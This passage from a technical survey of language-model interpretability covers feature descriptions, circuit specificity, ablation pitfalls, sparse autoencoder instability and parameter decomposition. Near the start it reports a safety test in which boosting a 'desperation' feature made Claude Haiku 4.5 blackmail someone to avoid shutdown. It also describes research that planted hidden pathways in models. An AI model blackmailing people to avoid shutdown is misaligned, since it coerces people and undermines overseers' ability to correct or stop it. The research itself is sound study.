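A wider test of the idea used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature would steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and each ranking was scored from 0, with the right feature first, to 1, with it last. Guessing would average 0.5.

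| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the examples alone was barely better than guessing. Adding downstream connections helped modestly, though the sample was only ten groups. The approach also identified the right feature in a safety test in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one connected to features about acting on desperation, and only that one made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail when boosted.

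What a feature does depends on its connections and on the prompt. Examples of what activates it are still useful because they show when it could have an effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions performed best overall when they combined evidence about what activates a feature with evidence about how it affects the model's output.

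### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A claim about a circuit usually covers a whole task, such as addition. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that such a circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units matter from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. They tested both properties in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage, and easy and hard science questions.

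For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. The circuit for the task, S, contains the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, then

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

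where the bars mean the number of units in a set. To check that S matters, they set its outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from a control set, chosen at random from outside S and matched to it in size and in types of unit. On 200 new examples, they calculated

necessity = (accuracy without control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of intact model

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and removing the others lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

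They repeated everything with two methods of estimating a unit's contribution, EAP-IG and RelP. The table gives median reuse and the averages of the other two measures.

| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
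| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. Li and Subramani also tested SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, which behaved much like neurons. The latents' average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for that model's neurons and over 90% for its heads and layers. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The latents' main advantage was that their circuits had about a tenth as many units.

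The larger units have low specificity because the tasks share many of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Removing a layer that every task needs damages every task, much as removing certain transistors stopped all three games on the microprocessor.

Part of the overlap in the Gemma models also follows from the choice of circuit size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and the top 10% of its heads and layers is 24 units. If all 24 are MLP layers, any two circuits must share at least 22 of them, and only two MLP layers remain outside each circuit, too few for a matching control set. The specificity gap under EAP-IG is just as close to zero in the Llama models, whose circuits contain many more heads, so this is only part of the explanation.

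A neuron or latent can keep the same role even if few prompts reuse it. A latent that represents the name "Mary" could have the same role every time and still matter only in sentences about Mary, so it would never reach the 50% threshold. Something like this seems to happen in the indirect-object task. Removing the 256 latents shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important latents cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

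A researcher who says that a circuit belongs to a task needs to show that removing other tasks' circuits damages that task less than removing its own. Some circuits may meet this standard. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and layers that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and other tasks lost 25%. No other task they tested had a set of components so clearly specific to it.

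The division of work among neurons may also be clearer in larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) took the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to a given domain in the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 and replaced their activations with averages. In two of the domains, this lowered accuracy by 6.2 and 8.0 percentage points on the domain's own tasks but by only 0.6 points on other tasks. This fits the results for neurons in smaller models, but it doesn't show whether the same neurons matter on every example.

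A model may work the same way on different inputs even when researchers find different circuits for them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, and the researchers varied how common the words were. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one group of words, such as rare ones. But adding those connections to the ones all the circuits shared also helped on other words, by 81% to 97% as much.

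### When the ablation creates the result

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that how much these connections appeared to help depended heavily on the kind of ablation. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 0.756 when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with values from another input, but by only 0.141 when they used averages and 0.004 when they used zeros.

The choice of replacement values also affects whether the connections look specialised. With values from other inputs, the connections helped slightly more on the kind of words used to find them. The difference was statistically significant only with these values, not with averages or zeros, so Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the method. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because in the three largest models the difference was larger with averages (0.048 to 0.069) than with values from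 other inputs (0.016 to 0.028), though more uncertain. With zeros, those models performed so badly that there was almost nothing to compare.

Replacing a part's output with its average can also mislead, because the average may be a value the network never produces. Suppose a head writes 1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, and the two are equally common. The average is 0, which the head never writes in normal use. If some later neurons respond only to values near 0, the replacement will activate them. The experimenter will then measure the effect of losing the head's information combined with the effect of neurons that are normally inactive.

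Taking values from another input keeps each number within its usual range, but the combination can still be abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions push activations outside their usual range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses and that still gives the expected answer.

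In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model does not normally use. They planted pathways in four language models. These pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change, but unusual activations could trigger them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to tell whether an intervention had succeeded because of them.

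An altered activation's distance from normal ones did not reliably identify the bad cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than the others. A better test forced later neurons back into their usual ranges and checked how much of the answer remained. It worked well when individual neurons had left those ranges, but not reliably when only their combination was unusual. Searching for the most effective intervention made the problem worse. On the same task, when a planted pathway drove neurons out of their usual ranges, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions found by a standard search method worked mostly through that pathway.

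In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test of verb agreement. Liu and Chen designed that test to provoke false successes by making the search avoid the directions most likely to carry the real information. The 30% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary experiments. The 0.8% may be too low, because the check can miss unusual combinations of values that are each within the normal range.

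Some findings do not depend on how a part is removed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add 1 to every sum. Removing a certain group of heads made it give ordinary sums every time, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values from a matching prompt. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

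Rankings of individual parts seem more sensitive to the choice of replacement. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time when they replaced outputs with zeros and 75% when they used averages. When they removed the name movers first, the figure was at least 94% with all four replacements they tried. Repeating an ablation with two or three replacements is worth the small extra effort because it reduces the risk of describing a role that the experiment created.

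### Writing the context into the description

A part whose effect changes with context can still follow a stable rule if the rule includes the context. In the example with g, "raises the score in English and lowers it in French" is correct in both languages. For the real hex-code feature, "promotes green" is wrong for the question about grass, but "promotes green when the model is writing a hex code" covers both prompts. The researchers worked out this condition from the feature's connections before trying the second prompt.

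Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, provide evidence that a few conditions may sometimes be enough to describe how a part's role changes with context. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task by finding the signals that make each head attend where it does. The circuits fell into clear clusters, which depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and more on details of the wording in Pythia 160M. The same heads appeared in different clusters but received different signals. When they translated the task into other languages, the model again reused heads, but often with signals specific to the language.

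A description such as "copies the name that the sentence has not repeated" can therefore stay accurate when the prompt changes, while an account of how the head finds that name needs a separate clause for each cluster. A handful of clusters is manageable, but if a part's effect depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there can be 1,024 cases, and each may need its own entry if the conditions interact freely. If each condition only adds or subtracts a fixed amount, eleven numbers are enough: a starting value and one adjustment for each condition.

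The best test of a description of a part's role is to write it from some contexts and use it to predict the part's effect in others. If the description needs another clause for every new kind of prompt, it only lists past results. Any conditions it includes must also be recognisable without running the experiment, since "promotes green whenever it affects the answer" would fit any outcome.

Sometimes we can describe the context accurately only by giving the activity of another component. In the earlier example, g might follow no pattern as simple as English or French, so nobody could predict the effect of a without measuring g. The product a·g would still have a constant effect on the score, and it would make more sense to describe the two components together.

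## Whether there is one correct set of parts

Plato compared good classification to carving an animal at its joints, a phrase interpretability researchers have borrowed. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but doesn't carve the network at its joints, because the description is needlessly long and many neurons have several meanings. This criticism assumes that the network has joints, or natural divisions. An animal's joints are in the same place no matter who carves it, so one test is whether different methods and training runs divide a network in the same places.

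Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find such a set.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE with a larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

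Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0.3) on base64 letters and (1, −0.3) on base64 digits. If a dictionary has only one latent for these inputs, the best direction is (1, 0), which reconstructs each vector with a squared error of 0.09. If it has two, it can use separate directions for letters and digits and reconstruct both vectors exactly, still with one latent active at a time. Keeping a latent for what letters and digits have in common would not lower the training loss.

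A general latent can also fail to respond to some cases that a more specific latent covers. David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for words that begin with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short", and both are present at strength 1 when the input is "short". Two separate latents would need scores of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with a score of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises the total score, so it favours a "short" latent that includes the direction for S and a general latent that stays inactive on that word. The general latent still responds to "sun" and "silver", so its top examples make it look like a clean detector of words that begin with S, and the gap shows up only if someone tests it on "short".

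Favouring fewer active latents can produce latents that combine simpler features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every object with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no separate latent for blue.

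### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones to find out what the larger SAEs learn. They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the reconstruction probably now contains the same information twice.

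They found latents of both kinds. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", with no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest SAE. On text where this latent was active, the smallest SAE's error was 22% higher than on other text, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, so the smallest SAE was incomplete.

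Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents, to see whether the latents could be broken into smaller parts. The second SAE represented each latent with about four entries from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein was split into entries that included scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When a language model read descriptions of a latent's entries, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

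This is weaker evidence than the missing latents. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and its training favors the same sparsity that can produce a latent for blue squares. Even an exact breakdown would show only where the directions point. The network might still use Einstein as a single unit, if later layers respond to the whole direction and never to its German or scientific part. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

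### The same data with a different starting point

SAEs with different dictionary sizes learn different latents, which is not very surprising because researchers choose the size. Latents that depend on training's random starting values are more troubling. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different starting values, and the runs shared only about 30% of their latents.

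Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had one within about 46 degrees of it, which is close in a space of 768 dimensions, where most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With longer training, the share of these unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%.

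Removing unstable latents changed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents also tend to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

Although these latents do not reappear individually, Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run did almost as well on another. This is probably because many sets of axes span the same space, so two runs can recover the same plane with different axes. To show that this can happen, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and SAEs found them in nearly every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and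 latents for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By one measure, the unstable latents fill roughly 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two regions that large have to overlap a good deal, so the classifier is probably better evidence than the overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

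Some instability comes from the training method. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked GPT-2's latents by how much damage removing each one caused, and found that on average 47 of the top 50 failed to reappear in another run. They traced the problem to a few very large activation values, which put most of the variation in the activations along a single direction. Each run rebuilt that direction from a different group of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. However, the share of all latents in a dictionary that reappeared stayed at 44–68%.

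The rule that limits the number of active latents also affects their stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable latents (0.3%) in SAEs with the older penalty on total scores, although these SAEs explained 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%. There is less evidence about training data. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Seonglae Cho and colleagues, who found that latents were more stable across runs when the SAEs were trained on text the model itself had generated. Cho and colleagues think that outside text can include material unlike anything the model has learned to handle.

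### How many circuits fit one small network

A computer can check every possible circuit in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

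Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Algorithms that always give the same answers can use different intermediate steps, so saying that a network uses one can be quite different from saying that it uses another. For example, one way to compute XOR is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", and answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer 1 if either is true.

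A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. It is an OR gate if any activation above 0.2 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. It may be best described as roughly counting how many inputs are 1. Méloux and colleagues allowed only logic gates as explanations, so some of the ambiguity may come from forcing a graded quantity into two values.

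The problem got worse in wider networks. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but performs far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

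Their test for circuits is also easier to pass than it sounds, because a circuit counts as perfect if it gives the right answers by itself, whether or not the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also justify leaving out the other components.

### What a list of directions leaves out

An SAE's dictionary lists directions but not how they are arranged, and sometimes the model's computation depends heavily on that arrangement. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line should end.

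Some of the text language models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To continue it correctly, a model needs to track the length of the current line and the line width, and work out whether the next word will fit. Its input is token numbers, so it has to learn to count characters. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model was predicting the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

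In the first layers, attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Ten features represent the total. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, with two or three active at most counts. When the researchers averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a single twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Each feature covers a stretch of this curve. Someone who studied the features separately could label all ten correctly and still miss how they fit together. Nearby counts have similar activations, while the twists help keep the activations for distant counts distinct. No single head can produce the whole curve, so many heads each supply a piece.

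The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads compare the two by rotating one curve against the other. A circle gives a simplified version. Suppose the model places a count of c at the angle αc and a line width of k at the angle αk. If a head rotates the count by a further αd, the dot product of the two unit vectors is

cos α(k − c − d)

which is largest when exactly d characters remain. If α is 2 degrees, the width is 50 and the count is 42, a head with d = 8 gets 1 and a head with d = 30 gets 0.72. The cosine changes slowly near its peak, so one head gives only a blurred estimate. Several heads with different values of d can together estimate the remaining space much more precisely.

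The model then has to compare the number of characters remaining, r, with the length of the likely next word, w. It represents the two in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. If it put both on the same axis, later layers could read only their sum, and 8 remaining characters with a 5-letter word would give the same result as 5 remaining characters with an 8-letter word. When the axes are perpendicular, later layers can compute w − r and predict a line break if the result is positive.

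Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve for counting. When they replaced the activations in the curve's six dimensions with the averages for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to end the line changed. Removing those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. The features were more useful at the start, because an earlier attempt to find the mechanism without them had made little progress. But they break the explanation into many small pieces and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler, but researchers usually have to know which quantity to look for before they can find one. This is easy for a character count but much harder for something like politeness.

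Dictionaries might also differ because the shape of a smooth curve doesn't determine how many features are needed to mark positions along it. In this case, though, dictionaries of different sizes contained much the same counting features, with some splitting by line width.

### Looking for parts in the weights

SAEs divide up activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition is the main attempt to divide up the weights that do the computing. Braun and colleagues introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. It looks for components that meet three criteria:

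- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights. This is stricter than matching its outputs, because different weights can give the same outputs.
- Minimality: reproducing the network's output on any one input takes as few components as possible.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

The method treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for vectors of the same length that satisfy

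θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output by calculating how the output would change if the weights changed slightly. It then adds up only the components with the largest contributions and runs the network with the resulting weights. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original and the sum of all the components stays close to the original weights, θ. Training also penalises components whose matrices read from or write to more independent directions than necessary.

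Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks where they knew the right answer. One network stores five features in two dimensions, so its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. When only the second feature is present, the other four columns multiply zeros, and removing them makes almost no difference. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros everywhere else. The method found all five. Their columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix, could have found at most two components. In another test, the method found a separate component for each of 100 functions that a network computed with only 50 neurons, though some components also contained part of a second function.

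Every component in this method is as large as the network, so a hundred components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 6.7 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with much smaller pieces of individual matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, each piece takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

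In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used such pieces to decompose the layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average about 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. The main improvement was a harder test, in which the method labels some pieces as unimportant for each input and then searches for the way of removing them, partly or completely, that does the most damage. Training reduces that damage.

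This new test rules out decompositions that have a separate piece for every text in the training data and count only that piece as important when the model reads that text. Such a decomposition would reproduce every output but explain nothing. It fails the test because the pieces for other texts must not affect the output, whether they are present or absent, so they cannot each contain their own copy of the computation.

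The test seems to prevent splitting for the same reason. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a different definition of use. In transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, the number of latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The pieces also span attention heads. One pair, for example, makes the model attend to recent tokens through several heads in the same layer, which suggests that heads are not always the right units to divide a model into.

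Altering some combinations of the decomposition's supposedly unimportant pieces still ruins the output, and a longer search finds worse combinations. The divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, and a different measure might well lead to different pieces. A steady number of pieces does not show that another training run would find the same ones.

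A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to narrow the choice, by tying each piece to a feature that it reads or writes. The paper decomposes all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, but only one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The largest models whose layers these methods have fully decomposed therefore have about a hundred million parameters.

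To compare pieces of the Qwen3 matrix, Cao and colleagues gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. It picked the odd one out 57% of the time for their pieces and 22% of the time for pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, while guessing would give 20%. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, which learns from the output of the whole model. Cao and colleagues also left out the test that seems to prevent splitting. Their features come from an encoder like an SAE's, so their pieces may likewise depend on dictionary size and starting values.

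### Whether networks have joints

All this disagreement has three possible explanations: the tools are immature, several decompositions are equally correct, or networks have no natural parts.

If the tools are immature, better ones should agree more often, and methods that make different assumptions should find the same parts. Agreement between two runs of the same method is weaker evidence, because both may have the same bias toward latents such as "blue square". Some evidence fits this explanation well. Removing one dominant direction made the most important latents far more stable, and a stricter test stopped parameter decomposition from splitting. But between a third and just over half of all latents still fail to reappear after Delisle and Tan's correction. Evidence from different methods is limited. Cao and colleagues found that their pieces tend to affect features with similar meanings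 in a separately trained SAE, but their method resembles an SAE, so the check is not fully independent.

If several decompositions are equally correct, researchers should be able to translate one into another, and all of them should predict the same result for every experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics in physics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. In language models, the closest example is the ten counting features and their curve.

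The rival interpretations of the XOR network may not be equivalent in this way. Suppose one researcher calls the neuron in the earlier example an OR gate and another calls it an AND gate. They can set the neuron's output to 0.4 and see whether later neurons treat that value more like 1 or more like 0. The two interpretations predict different results, so accepting both would be a mistake.

If networks have no natural parts, SAEs trained on a real network should agree with each other no more than SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. The share of stable latents was much smaller in the random network, even though automatic descriptions of its latents could still score well. The two networks were meant to differ only in their weights, so neither the text nor the SAE method alone can explain the stable latents in the trained model. A network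 without natural parts should also show strong interactions whichever units researchers choose. In tests by Ma and colleagues, however, the effects of SAE latents were closer to additive than those of randomly rotated pieces.

It seems most likely that networks divide into natural parts in some places and not in others. About half of GPT-2's latents reappear so reliably that they probably correspond to something real. The region that the unstable latents share may have no preferred axes, and the right unit may be the whole region. This would fit Hu and colleagues' advice to look for what stays the same when individual components change.

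Researchers could test such a region by rotating its axes and measuring how close to additive the effects of the resulting pieces are at each angle. If the same angle is clearly best in every run, the SAEs have missed a natural way to divide the region, but if every angle does equally well, there is probably no natural division to find.

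## How much accuracy is given up for an account people can follow

An account that a person can follow will leave something out, whichever parts researchers choose. A sparse autoencoder doesn't fully reconstruct the network's activations, a circuit omits most of the network, and a label such as "Texas" covers only some of what activates a latent. Researchers can measure part of this loss by replacing the network with the simplified account and seeing how much performance drops.

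### The trade-off curve

For an SAE, the experimenter runs the model on ordinary text and, at one layer, replaces each activation vector x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. The later layers run as usual on the replacement. The experimenter then compares the model's loss with its usual loss. (A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.)

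Repeating this with accounts of different sizes gives a curve of added loss against size. Size might mean the number of latents active at once, nodes in a graph or connections in a circuit. A researcher moves along the curve by changing how heavily training penalises active latents, and a better method gives less added loss at every size.

Both ends of the curve are useless. One end is the network itself, which adds no loss but which nobody can follow. The other is a slogan such as "the model predicts plausible text", which is easy to understand but gives no probabilities.

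A good position on the curve can also be misleading, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, by giving each possible vector its own latent. Such a dictionary would just be a lookup table, even though it would look both simple and accurate. A fair measure of size therefore has to count the whole dictionary as well as the latents active on one input.

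### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. By a common measure it did very well. If L is the model's usual loss, Lₛ its loss with the SAE substituted and L₀ its loss when the activations are set to zero, the measure is

share recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

and the SAE scored 98.2%. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was that of a model trained with only about 10% of the compute.

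The two figures are compatible because setting a whole layer's activations to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. Suppose the model's usual loss is 2, zeroing the layer raises it to 12, and training with a tenth of the compute would give 2.24. An SAE that also gives 2.24 recovers nearly 98% of the loss, but it cancels the improvement from the other nine tenths of the compute.

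A larger dictionary reduces reconstruction error only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs. It implies that with 32 latents active at a time, about 20% of the variation in the activations would remain unexplained however large the dictionary was.

The SAEs' reconstruction error also has structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict it from the original activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. A linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same as SAEs grew, if the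 number of active latents stayed fixed. This part also raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the model evidently used some of what the SAEs missed.

More recent figures are better in some respects. In 2026, Delisle and Tan substituted SAEs at one middle layer in each of nine open models, and the loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 8% to 21%. These figures are hard to compare with the GPT-4 result because the dictionaries were far smaller than the one for GPT-4 and nobody has converted the losses into training compute.

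Delisle and Tan also showed that the usual reconstruction score can hide a great deal. If a share w of all the variation in the activations lies along one direction, then

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where U is the unexplained share overall, U₁ the unexplained share along that direction and U₂ the unexplained share everywhere else. In Qwen2.5 7B, w is about 0.999. The SAE rebuilt that one direction almost perfectly and left 33% of everything else unexplained, which gives an overall score of 99.96%. Setting that direction aside during training reduced the damage from substitution by up to 44%.

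### Rebuilding the activations or matching the outputs

An account can reconstruct an activation vector closely without preserving the network's output, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the vector is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. Replacing the vector with (10, 0) captures 99% of its squared length but loses all the information the later layers use, while replacing it with (0, 1) captures only 1% and leaves the output unchanged.

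A milder effect seems to occur in real models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested two simplified versions of an MLP layer. One was a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the layer's output from its input using a sparse set of learned features. The other kept only the layer's most active neurons, around 50 for each token, and applied a learned linear correction to their combined output. The transcoders reconstructed the layer's output much better, but the pruned layer kept the model's predictions closer to the original.

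Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained to match the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct. The transcoders were still easier to read. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never was.

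Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition offers a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders in their 67-million-parameter model. Neither measure depends on how the account reaches its answer. Part of the appeal of parameter decomposition is that its pieces come from the model's own weights. A transcoder replaces part of the model, so researchers have to check separately whether it works in the same way as the original.

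### From Dallas to Austin in five steps

Attribution graphs give up a lot of generality, since each explains only one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The question is whether the model works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

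A cross-layer transcoder replaces the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. On the Dallas prompt, some features respond to Dallas, some to Texas and some to the idea of a capital, while others promote particular answers.

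A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder leaves out how neurons combine within a layer and some of the steps between layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of separate transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer in the real model, it does not show this.

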